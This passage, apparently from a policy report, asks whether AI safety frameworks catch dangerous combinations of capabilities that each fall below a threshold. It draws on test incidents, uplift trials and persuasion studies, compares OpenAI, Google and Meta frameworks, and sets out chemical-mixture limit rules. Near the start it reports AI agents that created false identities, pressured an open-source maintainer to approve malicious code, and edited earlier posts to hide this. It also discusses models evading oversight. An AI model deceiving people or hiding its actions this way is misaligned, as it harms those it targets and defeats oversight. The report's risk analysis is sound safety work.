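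AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and has found no resulting real-world harm.

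This case passes the domain test better than any other. The agent wrote code, kept up false identities and changed its plan after a setback, which drew on cyber ability, persuasion, deception and planning. Nobody had asked it to combine these abilities; its task was a cyber security challenge, and AISI concludes that the deception arose as a by-product of pursuing it. A tester who checked only whether the agent solved the challenge would have missed the deception.

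These numbers are a weaker guide to frequency than they seem, because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 accounted for the other nine of the ten runs, out of 43 it took part in. Those nine were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

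The test conditions also made the behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous uses. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to break the rules to solve the challenge. But some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

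The technical work got the agent as far as a human reviewer, but the attempt failed at the social step when the reviewer refused. One refusal is too little evidence to estimate how often such pressure would work. AISI judges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The main weakness of this case is that AISI does not state how the two models compared with their developers' thresholds. But the developers had built filters against cyber misuse, which suggests they thought the models' cyber ability was worth guarding against. It would be a stretch to describe this as several modest abilities adding up. The case is better evidence that a model with one strong ability will use others when that one isn't enough.

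### A laboratory trial in which better steps did not mean more successes

Nobody knows what would have happened in any of these incidents without the model. A randomised trial can show what difference a model makes by comparing people who have one with similar people who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. Roughly half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers.

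The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Yet the group with models did better at most individual stages. At growing cells, 68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and more people with models than without completed 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models raised the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped modestly, but they might have made no difference or even slightly lowered the chance of success.

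Problems with DNA assembly can partly explain why help with the steps did not lead to more successes overall. Completing the assembly was the only step where the group with models did worse, and because nobody could skip it, failure there made gains elsewhere useless. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for this task. Participants who used them made their first request for materials sooner, but they were no quicker to request the right ones.

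Much of the models' help also came early in the tasks. They helped more people start each task and get further into it, but someone who completed four-fifths of a task still counted as a failure. Some of the skills required may be hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Chance could also have affected the result, because so few people finished. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. The trial had only about a 36 per cent probability of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence.

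The trial's plan is almost a realistic version of the three-step example. Hong and colleagues simulated possible results to decide how many participants they needed.

| Core task | Assumed success without models | Assumed success with models | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 1.1 |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 1.5 |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 63% | 1.5 |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |

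No single task had an assumed uplift above a factor of 1.5, but the simulated uplift for the whole sequence was 2.1. Multiplying the three separate uplifts gives 2.4. The simulated figure is lower because the researchers assumed that people who succeeded at growing cells would be more likely to succeed at producing the virus, since the two tasks share skills. In a related forecasting exercise, biology experts and experienced forecasters also expected the models to more than double the success rate, from 12 to 27 per cent.

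The actual results did not show uplifts multiplying fully across tasks. The trial's pooled estimate of the uplift on the three core tasks together is 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. That is no larger than the estimate of 1.42 for a typical single task, and three independent uplifts of that size would multiply to 2.9. This is only weak evidence against full multiplication, because the whole trial had nine completions.

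The trial is a limited guide to combinations. All its tasks belong to biology, so it fails the domain test. Participants completed the tasks separately rather than as one project, and the researchers left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where abilities from other domains might be useful. One of the models was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had been unable to rule out as exceeding its threshold for biological ability, so not all of the models were clearly below every threshold. The models also date from mid-2025, and a later model that got the DNA assembly right could change the result sharply.

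### Separate skills and a whole attack

Cyber testing offers a more direct comparison between doing the parts and doing the whole. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of 2026, a set of expert-level exercises that each test a specific skill in isolation. It succeeded at 73 per cent of them. On the simulated 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, the same model averaged 22 steps but finished only three attempts out of ten. (Anterola and colleagues' figure was six. With only ten attempts, chance alone could produce a difference of that size.)

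The three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps each. Those seven typically got more than halfway but did not take over the network.

A model can do most of the steps and still rarely finish. If the 32 steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, and an attempt ends at the first failure, a model that succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time will finish 19 per cent of its attempts. At 98 per cent per step, it will finish 52 per cent. Few tests could reliably tell 95 from 98 per cent on a single step, but that difference nearly triples the chance of finishing.

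Scores on isolated skills made Mythos Preview look more capable than it was over a whole attack, so a developer who applies the per-domain rule to them might be too cautious. But the chance of completing an attack can also jump from one model to the next while the separate scores hardly move, in which case the developer might miss the added risk.

All 32 steps are cyber steps. A comparable test for combinations across domains would give one model a cyber exercise, a persuasion exercise and a task that needs both, then check whether the separate scores predict the combined one. AISI's accident in July came close to being such a combined task, but there was no separate persuasion score for comparison.

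### Is persuasion still a modest ability?

Recent experiments cast doubt on the assumption, behind much of the worry about combinations, that persuasion is one of a model's weaker abilities and becomes dangerous when it supports a cyber attack. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations with AI models or human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text message for a median of 14 minutes.

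The human persuaders had strong incentives, and some groups prepared extensively. They included the winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI models did 4.6 points better than the debaters. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When the debaters returned after about eight hours of practice with the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind.

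In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while professional canvassers from a company that had spent seven years raising money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

The models' advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made a model write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

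By the standard of human experts, then, AI persuasion in text conversations is no longer modest. It could still be below Google's critical level for manipulation, which concerns high-stakes settings. These participants were paid volunteers who discussed policy questions or gave away part of a £1 bonus. The models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

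A developer could reasonably conclude that persuasion whose effects fade does not threaten society by itself. OpenAI has dropped persuasion from its framework. But fading matters much less when persuasion is one step in a longer operation. An attacker who needs someone to cooperate once, today, doesn't need that person to stay persuaded for ten months. An ability can therefore fall short of a manipulation threshold based on lasting, large-scale influence and still be strong enough for the step of an attack that requires persuading someone.

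If a model persuades by supplying many specific claims, files from a network it has broken into would give it more to say, as they did in the extortion campaign. This is a conjecture that Hackenburg and colleagues did not test.

These results may not generalize far. The participants had agreed to take part and had little reason to be suspicious. The maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to pressure was reviewing code from strangers, which requires suspicion, and refused. The experiments also used only text between strangers, so they don't measure how well a model would do by voice or against someone whose job is to say no.

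### The cases against the three tests

None of these cases passes all three tests. None passes the severity test, and none clearly passes the threshold test.

The lack of a catastrophe in these cases doesn't show that joint criteria are unnecessary. No single-domain harm in these cases was catastrophic either, so the same reasoning would make developers' existing thresholds unnecessary too. The missing information about thresholds is easier to fix, because developers know which model an offender used, how it scored in each domain and which thresholds applied at the time. They could publish this whenever they disclose a case of misuse.

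| Case | Abilities from several domains? | Below every threshold? | Harm on the scale thresholds target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign (2025) | Largely: intrusion, data analysis and tailored threats | Unknown | No: demands of about $75,000 to $500,000 per victim |
| Espionage campaign (2025) | Hardly: almost all cyber | Unknown | None disclosed |
| AISI's agents and the software maintainer (2026) | Yes: cyber, persuasion, deception and planning | Unknown, but doubtful for cyber | No: the attempt failed |
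| Novices in a biology laboratory (2025 trial) | No: biology only | Not all: Anthropic could not clear Claude Opus 4 | No: harmless substitutes |
| 32-step simulated attack (2026) | No: cyber only | Unknown | No: simulation |
| Persuasion against human experts (2026) | No: persuasion only | Unknown | No: policy opinions and small donations |

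## Do current frameworks and laws have a rule for combinations?

Developers have published the rules they apply to capability scores, but not the scores that would show whether the models in those cases were below every threshold. OpenAI, Google and Meta each flag a model when its result in one domain or threat scenario is serious enough. None has a general rule that lets two below-threshold results from different domains add up to a flag. All three do consider certain combinations of abilities, mostly in scenarios where a model escapes human control.

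A developer can set a threshold for an ability, a threat scenario or an outcome, such as a number of deaths. With a scenario threshold, the developer asks whether the model would contribute substantially to a described attack, whichever abilities the attack uses. Ability thresholds are the most likely to miss combinations, because each covers only one ability. Scenario and outcome thresholds can cover combinations, but someone still has to think of the attack.

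### The worst result decides

The simplest rule is in the first version of OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. It would release a model only if all four ratings, after safeguards, were medium or below, and would continue developing it only if all four were high or below.

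OpenAI's sample scorecard has a row for each category and one for "unknown unknowns", but no row for a total. OpenAI sometimes mentions a model's overall risk but gives no formula for it. In effect, the overall score is the highest category rating, and one high rating is enough to block release.

Four categories with four levels each allow 256 profiles. OpenAI could release the 16 that are rated low or medium in every category, and its rule does not distinguish among them. Yet a model rated medium in all four would be quite useful to a criminal. By OpenAI's definitions, it could more than double the productivity of people carrying out cyber attacks, write text as persuasive as a typical opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, and complete varied chains of actions, including renting a server. OpenAI noted that persuasion at this level would significantly aid ordinary scams and spear phishing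 (deceptive messages written for a particular target). The extortion campaign of 2025 used a similar mix of capabilities.

OpenAI knew that the categories were "likely to interact with each other". It separated them partly for efficiency and to keep the list short. Separate categories also let specialists design tests and safeguards for their own field, which reduces the need for broader and more disruptive measures. OpenAI also explained that a rise in any one category was enough to trigger its commitments because waiting until all the categories rose together would be less cautious. That is a sound reason not to wait for all of them, but a developer could also act either when any one category is high or when several are moderately high, and OpenAI did not discuss this option.

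The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before release if a model reaches the High threshold in any of them, and safeguards during development if it reaches Critical. Google's rule for accepting a model has the same form, and so did Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.

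Google applies similar logic to updates of models it has already released. It fully reassesses an update only if the model's abilities have grown materially and Google believes the growth could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google gives the example of an update that reaches a critical level the earlier version had not reached. Because Google uses general tests of ability to spot material growth, it would probably notice an update that was a little better at everything. But if the update was still below every threshold, Google's reasons for accepting the earlier version would seem to still apply.

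Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version appeared in April 2026, doesn't add up a model's smaller contributions to several threat scenarios. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, describes scenarios that could lead to them, and sets a model's risk level through "aggregation of assessments" across the scenarios. But the worst scenario determines the level, because Meta rates a model as high-risk if it could contribute substantially to *any* scenario and as moderate or lower otherwise. If "substantially" meant raising the yearly chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point (Meta gives no such number), a model that added 0.9 points in each of Meta's eight cyber, chemical and biological scenarios would add about 7 points in all, and Meta would still rate it moderate.

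### Abilities that fall outside every category

A developer can't combine results it doesn't record. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new version as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its ban on political campaigning with its products, and its investigations of misuse.

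OpenAI tracks a category of capabilities only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the capability to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that the risks of persuasion didn't meet these criteria.

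Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument entirely unpersuasive. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a society-wide response, but did not think this excused OpenAI. He pointed to the Critical level in the 2023 version of the framework, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

He objects that persuasion could be catastrophic by itself. Even if he is wrong, there is a second objection. The criteria apply to one area at a time, so an ability that does severe harm only when an attacker combines it with another may not meet them. The 2023 scorecard included a phishing test under persuasion, in which the model had to write an email that convinced employees to give up their login details, a step that can be part of a cyber attack. OpenAI can still run such a test as part of its cyber assessment, but persuasion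 no longer has a rating that a joint criterion could use.

OpenAI also dropped the ratings "low" and "medium" because it did not use them in its preparedness work. This is to be expected when a model's highest rating decides whether it can be released, since OpenAI could release a model with either rating. A joint criterion would need these ratings, or something like them, to distinguish a model that is moderately capable in several domains from one that isn't.

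A narrower gap comes from how OpenAI defines autonomous replication and adaptation, one of its *research categories*, which are abilities it studies but does not yet track. The category covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, but only if the model does so *without* using abilities from the tracked categories. This condition is presumably meant to avoid counting the same danger twice. Shevlane and colleagues' self-proliferating model, for example, might escape by exploiting a software flaw. If its hacking ability is below the High threshold, the model doesn't count under cybersecurity, and because it uses hacking at all, it doesn't count under replication either.

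Manipulation returned as a category in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, but without any levels. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and believes monitoring after release deals with dangers such as influence operations better than testing beforehand. This is plausible for a large campaign, which produces many messages that OpenAI can examine. Monitoring seems less suited to a single conversation that wins over one employee during a break-in. Google does have a level for harmful manipulation.

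### Where developers already combine abilities

Developers judge abilities together when the danger is a model that acts against their wishes. Google has a tracked level for misalignment that depends on both *situational awareness* (discovering and using relevant details of the setting in which the model runs) and *stealth* (getting around basic oversight). A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

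Google sets no separate minimum for stealth or awareness. It considers what the two would let the model do together, so a model with great stealth and limited awareness could in principle reach the level, as could a model with the opposite strengths. Google acts if it cannot rule out the danger. This is a joint criterion, except that Google puts both abilities in the same domain.

Because this is a tracked level, not a critical one, the consequences are mild. Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from using the model inside the company. If it finds that risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

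The other two companies do something similar. The middle of the three loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's governance framework describes a model that can both do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and reliably evade detection. One of Meta's scenarios is that a model's behaviour in tests fails to predict its behaviour after release, for example because the model can recognise a test and adapt to it. Meta also sets limits on a model's tendency to deceive or misbehave, which apply only once the model has reached certain levels of ability, so it combines what a model can do with what it tends to do.

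Developers probably combine abilities here, but not for misuse, because a model that acts alone must have every ability its plan requires. A person who misuses a model can supply whatever the model lacks, so it is natural for developers to focus on the most important thing the model contributes. This overlooks people who lack several abilities at once, whose chances of success a model can multiply the most.

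OpenAI connects misuse and autonomy in one of its research categories, *long-range autonomy*, which is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyber attack, without human direction, manipulating people where needed. OpenAI warns that if a model with this ability could also bypass technical controls, it might compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk. OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category. It therefore recognises a dangerous combination but responds only after a tracked capability reaches its threshold. A model just below High in cybersecurity, and not High in any other tracked category, would not trigger the report, however autonomous it was.

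A lack of autonomy can count in a model's favour when OpenAI decides whether a High model is safe to release, because one acceptable argument against the danger of misalignment is that the model can't carry out tasks by itself. But plenty of autonomy does not raise concern about a model below the High threshold.

Google calls machine learning research a "cross-cutting risk factor" for several paths to severe harm. Somebody with unrestricted access to a model that can do such research could then develop further models that reach the critical levels in other domains. Google recommends its strictest security for models that can fully automate the research, but it does not lower its cyber or CBRN threshold for a model that is good at machine learning.

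### Attacks that need more than one skill

Meta comes closest to covering combinations in misuse, because it starts from attacks and asks which abilities they require. In its first cyber scenario, an AI system contributes substantially to breaking into an organisation with typical security. The example abilities include planning and carrying out the intrusion, mapping the network, and writing personalised phishing messages on a massive scale. The third cyber scenario, mass fraud, involves choosing victims, inventing personalities, building trust over time, running tens of thousands of realistic accounts and moving the money. Meta has no domain for manipulation, but it assesses persuasion as part of these scenarios.

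Meta has also changed its standard in a way that makes it better suited to combinations. According to the change log, the main test in the 2025 version was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and now it is whether the model could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta defines the first as being an essential controlling factor in an outcome and the second as being a material factor. A model that gives moderate help with several steps of an attack may not be the controlling factor, but it could easily be a material one.

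Meta loosened the consequences of high and critical ratings at the same time. In 2025, a critical rating meant Meta would stop development, and a high rating meant it would not release the model. Meta can now proceed in both cases if its safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. More combinations may reach the higher ratings, but those ratings restrict Meta less than before.

The chemical and biological scenarios are narrower than the cyber ones. Meta's example abilities are scientific knowledge, using biological design software, explaining technical material to non-experts, and knowledge of operational methods. None of them is a cyber ability or a form of persuasion. Meta is withholding the full steps and abilities while it considers how to balance transparency and security, so its internal versions may include more.

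### Limits on harm in the law

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy laws on advanced AI, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its own approach.

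For this purpose, OpenAI has to deal with much smaller harms than those in its Preparedness Framework, which begins at thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI defines the risks in scope to include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. Even this lower limit is far above the ransom demands in the extortion campaign.

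Under an outcome threshold like this, fifty-one deaths count whether the attacker needed only cyber ability or a mixture of cyber ability, persuasion and chemistry. So, at least in principle, a developer who has to manage every foreseeable risk of that size also has to manage the risks that come from combinations of capabilities.

OpenAI meets these duties one category at a time. It has three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, and it decides whether to accept a model's risk by reviewing the tiers for each category and adding safety margins. For example, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. It has no rule for assessing the tiers in combination. Since OpenAI designed its framework to meet the baseline requirements in both California and the EU, it evidently does not believe that either requires such a rule, though a regulator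 might interpret the requirements more broadly.

The legal rules also use training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, as an indicator of general capability to help decide which models they cover. Meta likewise counts any model it trained with at least 10²⁶ operations as a frontier model. With thresholds like these, developers assess broadly capable models whatever the models are best at, but they do so one domain at a time.

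### OpenAI's revision

OpenAI's rules are the most likely to change soon. In August 2026 the company reported early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It plans to combine monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and release, and to take more account of the environments models operate in.

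One existing rule is triggered by a model's general capability, whichever domain the model is strong in. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains a model by reinforcement learning (rewarding good results) or evaluates one, if the work involves tools and the model is at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. The monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers, so OpenAI evidently thinks a broad trigger can be worth that much extra computing.

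None of the August measures combines results from different domains. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still judged Astra against the Critical cyber threshold of its existing framework. By November it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and a safety review before a model moves from one stage of development to the next. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Because this judgement covers the whole model, a reviewer could use it to raise a dangerous combination of abilities, but OpenAI sets out to combine protections, such as isolation and monitoring, rather than abilities.

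### Does a full scenario already cover the combination?

All three companies could reply that they don't need a separate rule for combinations, because they derive their thresholds from complete attacks. The Frontier Model Forum describes mapping pathways from models to severe outcomes as central to threat modelling. Google bases its critical levels on minimal sets of capabilities, and Meta tries to measure end-to-end pathways. In 2023 OpenAI chose its categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

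This reply is correct for every attack that somebody has written down and tested in full. Testers who let volunteers use the model throughout the three-step operation would already find the total uplift, and they would learn nothing new from a joint criterion.

The difficulty is with attacks that nobody has written down. Meta acknowledges that it cannot claim to have anticipated every threat scenario, and OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its list of categories was almost certainly not exhaustive. Four domains can be combined in eleven ways (six pairs, four groups of three and one group of all four), and each combination could include many attacks. Meta has published twelve scenarios. Two clearly draw on both cyber ability and persuasion, and none combines chemical or biological abilities with either.

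Specialists in one domain are most likely to miss attacks that depend on another. A developer might argue that experts have already thought of the plausible attacks and left out only far-fetched ones, which is probably true of many of the omissions. Combinations can also arise without a plan. In AISI's accident, the agents turned to deception during a cyber exercise although nobody had asked them to.

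OpenAI's tripwires would also miss an attack that uses medium abilities in three categories. Even if every catastrophe involves at least one of the categories, some may not require a high rating in any of them.

A developer can also define a threshold by a full scenario and then use a narrower test to decide whether a model needs the full assessment. For its first two cyber scenarios, Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles in several categories. In its example standard, a model needs no further assessment if it solves fewer than 75 per cent of the puzzles in every category, with ten tries at each. If every try has the same chance of success, 75 per cent corresponds to solving a puzzle about 13 per cent of the time on a single try, so the bar is low. A model that scores below it is unlikely to complete a long attack by itself, and the most capable models are likely to score well above it.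 But the puzzles do not test phishing, which Meta lists among the abilities for the first scenario. A model that was poor at puzzles and excellent at phishing would not get the full assessment, even though it could help an attacker who already had the technical skills.

OpenAI has a similar first stage. It runs automated tests that stand in for each capability threshold. If none reaches its warning level, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has no High or Critical capability and recommend nothing further. The group sees the results from all categories in one report and can ask for deeper research, and OpenAI expects it to use holistic judgement. The group could therefore notice that a model is close to several thresholds at once, but OpenAI does not instruct it to look for this.

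The table compares the five documents.

| Document | What the threshold is attached to | How the developer puts results together | Treatment of combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Ability in each of four categories | The highest category rating decides | Acknowledges that categories interact, but has no rule for it |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Ability in each of three categories, derived from threat models | One High or Critical threshold is enough | Pairs autonomy with a tracked ability, but only once the tracked ability is High or Critical |
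| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026, for California and the EU | Tiers of ability, with a definition of severe harm behind them | Reviews the tiers for each category | Combines autonomy and evasion within loss of control; no tiers for manipulation |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 2026 | Ability, defined mostly by the harm it would add | One critical or tracked level is enough | Joins stealth and situational awareness within one domain; treats machine learning research as a factor in several paths to harm |
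| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, 2026 | Contribution to a threat scenario | The worst scenario decides | Covers several abilities within a scenario, but does not add up contributions across scenarios |

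## How do other fields set limits for things that are tolerable alone but not together?

Outside AI, regulators have formulas for adding up results that each fall below a limit. They use them for chemicals that people absorb together, the air and noise in a factory, dangerous substances stored on one site, and the many ways an aircraft can fail. Each formula depends on a claim about how separate dangers combine, and some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

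### Eight weak chemicals

Some industrial chemicals weakly mimic the sex hormone oestrogen. Toxicologists usually test them one at a time and look for the *no-observed-effect concentration*, the highest tested concentration at which they could not statistically distinguish the result from no exposure. In *Something from "nothing"* (2002), Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp tested whether eight such chemicals would have an effect together when each was below its own no-observed-effect concentration.

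They used yeast cells that respond visibly to oestrogenic chemicals, and measured the response to each chemical over a range of concentrations. They then mixed the eight in proportion to their potency, so that no single chemical could account for the result. With each chemical at half its no-observed-effect concentration, the mixture produced up to 40 per cent of the maximum response. They also tested a stricter limit, half the concentration that would produce 1 per cent of the maximum. No chemical had a measurable effect on its own at that level, but the mixture still did.

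Toxicologists have two main theories about what to expect from a mixture. *Dose addition*, also called concentration addition, applies to chemicals that act on the same biological target in the same way. Each chemical is then like a stronger or weaker version of the others, so half an effective dose of one can replace half an effective dose of another. Write cᵢ for the concentration of chemical i in the mixture, and Dᵢ for the concentration at which it would produce a certain effect by itself. The mixture produces that effect when

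c₁ ÷ D₁ + c₂ ÷ D₂ + … + cₙ ÷ Dₙ = 1.

*Independent action* applies to chemicals that cause the effect through different mechanisms. If chemical i alone produces a fraction Eᵢ of the maximum effect, the mixture produces

1 − (1 − E₁) × (1 − E₂) × … × (1 − Eₙ).

This is the same calculation as for an actor who has several separate routes to one goal.

The two theories give different predictions when the response to a chemical is not proportional to the dose, which is often the case. Suppose that at low doses, doubling the dose quadruples the response, and that each of the eight chemicals is at half the concentration that produces 1 per cent of the maximum. Each one alone produces about 0.25 per cent. Under independent action, the eight together produce about 2 per cent. Under dose addition, they are equivalent to a single chemical at four times its 1 per cent concentration, which produces about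 14 per cent on a typical S-shaped curve. If the response were proportional to the dose, both theories would predict about 4 per cent. The difference between the predictions grows as the curve gets steeper.

Dose addition has to be right when all the doses are of the same chemical. If somebody pours one chemical from eight bottles with different labels, and each bottle holds too little to have a visible effect, the cells still receive all eight portions. The eight chemicals that Silva and colleagues tested were not identical, but they all activate the oestrogen receptor, so the researchers had reason to expect something similar. The measured response agreed closely with dose addition, while independent action and adding up the eight separate effects both clearly underestimated it.

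The chemicals did not make each other stronger. In *Endocrine Disruption*, a talk about these experiments, Kortenkamp pointed out that anyone expecting independent action would have mistaken the result for a synergy, an effect larger than the separate results predict. He thought researchers had focused too much on synergies and too little on ordinary addition, which can make several harmless doses harmful together.

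In theory, independent action is more reassuring, because a mixture of chemicals that each have exactly zero effect also has zero effect. Kortenkamp objects that nobody can measure zero. One hundred chemicals that each produce 1 per cent of the maximum effect would together produce 63 per cent even under independent action, and at 0.1 per cent each they would still produce 9.5 per cent. When he fitted a curve to his group's data for one form of the pesticide DDT, the no-observed-effect concentration corresponded to about 9 per cent of the maximum effect. The fewer concentrations a laboratory tests and the more its results vary, the higher this supposedly harmless level tends to be, so a weak test makes a chemical look safer. AI developers have the same problem with small trials, such as the one with novices in a biology laboratory.

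The yeast results may not apply to a whole animal. After the talk, a listener objected that a body regulates its own hormones, so the effects might not add up as they do in a dish. Kortenkamp agreed that each new setting needs its own experiment. A later study, *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture*, tested live fish and found that oestrogenic chemicals, at concentrations that had no effect individually, together produced a response of more than 50 per cent. Evans, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2012), in *Additive Mixture Effects of Estrogenic Chemicals in Human Cell-Based Assays*, tested mixtures of up to 17 chemicals. They describe dose addition as a good predictor overall, though some studies had found small deviations from it.

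All of this evidence concerns chemicals that act in a similar way. The EU's scientific committees had no robust evidence about mixtures of chemicals that act independently, according to a summary by GreenFacts, which explains scientific reports to the public. But they thought such mixtures were very unlikely to be a health concern if each chemical was at or below its no-effect level. This is plausible for a handful of chemicals, but Kortenkamp's arithmetic is a reason to be less sure about hundreds. For the many chemicals whose way of acting is unknown, the committees prefer to assume dose addition, because it is the more cautious of the two theories.

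### Adding up fractions of a limit

Workplace rules use dose addition in a simplified form, the *sum of fractions*. Employers in the United States must keep each contaminant in the air below a limit, averaged over an eight-hour day. If there are several contaminants, the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) requires the employer to divide the concentration of each one by its limit and add up the results:

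C₁ ÷ L₁ + C₂ ÷ L₂ + … + Cₙ ÷ Lₙ ≤ 1.

In the official example, three substances have limits of 1,000, 200 and 200 parts per million, and workers breathe them at 500, 45 and 40. The sum is 0.5 + 0.225 + 0.2 = 0.925, which is acceptable. If the last two concentrations rose to 80 and 60, the sum would be 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2, and the employer would be in breach even though no substance exceeded half its limit. The rule was unchanged in a copy of the Code of Federal Regulations checked in July 2026.

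This is the dose-addition formula with the legal limit in place of the equally effective dose Dᵢ. The substitution works well if the substances cause the same kind of harm and the limits represent about the same amount of it. If one substance damages the liver and another irritates the nose, exposure to half the limit of each gives a sum of 1, but neither organ has received more than half of what regulators tolerate. The formula covers any "mixture of air contaminants", so an employer who applies it literally will sometimes reduce exposures whose effects do not add up. Regulators may reasonably accept these unnecessary reductions, since they would otherwise have to know how every pair of substances interacts.

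The case for adding exposures together is stronger when they are all of one kind. Noise is an example, since all of it reaches the same ears. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, divides the time workers spend at each sound level by the time allowed at that level, then adds the results. In its example, a worker spends a quarter of an hour at a level allowed for half an hour, half an hour at 100 decibels (allowed for two hours) and an hour and a half at 90 decibels (allowed for eight). The sum is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.188 = 0.938, just under the limit of 1.

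On a graph of exposure to two substances, separate limits allow a rectangle. The sum rule allows only the triangle below the diagonal joining the two limits, which is half the area. With three substances, it allows a sixth of the volume that separate limits allow. The rule changes nothing for an employer with one contaminant, but an employer with many has much less room than the separate limits suggest.

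### Three separate sums for dangerous sites

The EU's rules on major industrial accidents, known as Seveso III, also add up fractions, but only within groups of hazards. They set two quantities for each category of dangerous substance. A site that holds the smaller quantity must meet "lower-tier" requirements, and one that holds the larger quantity must meet stricter "upper-tier" requirements.

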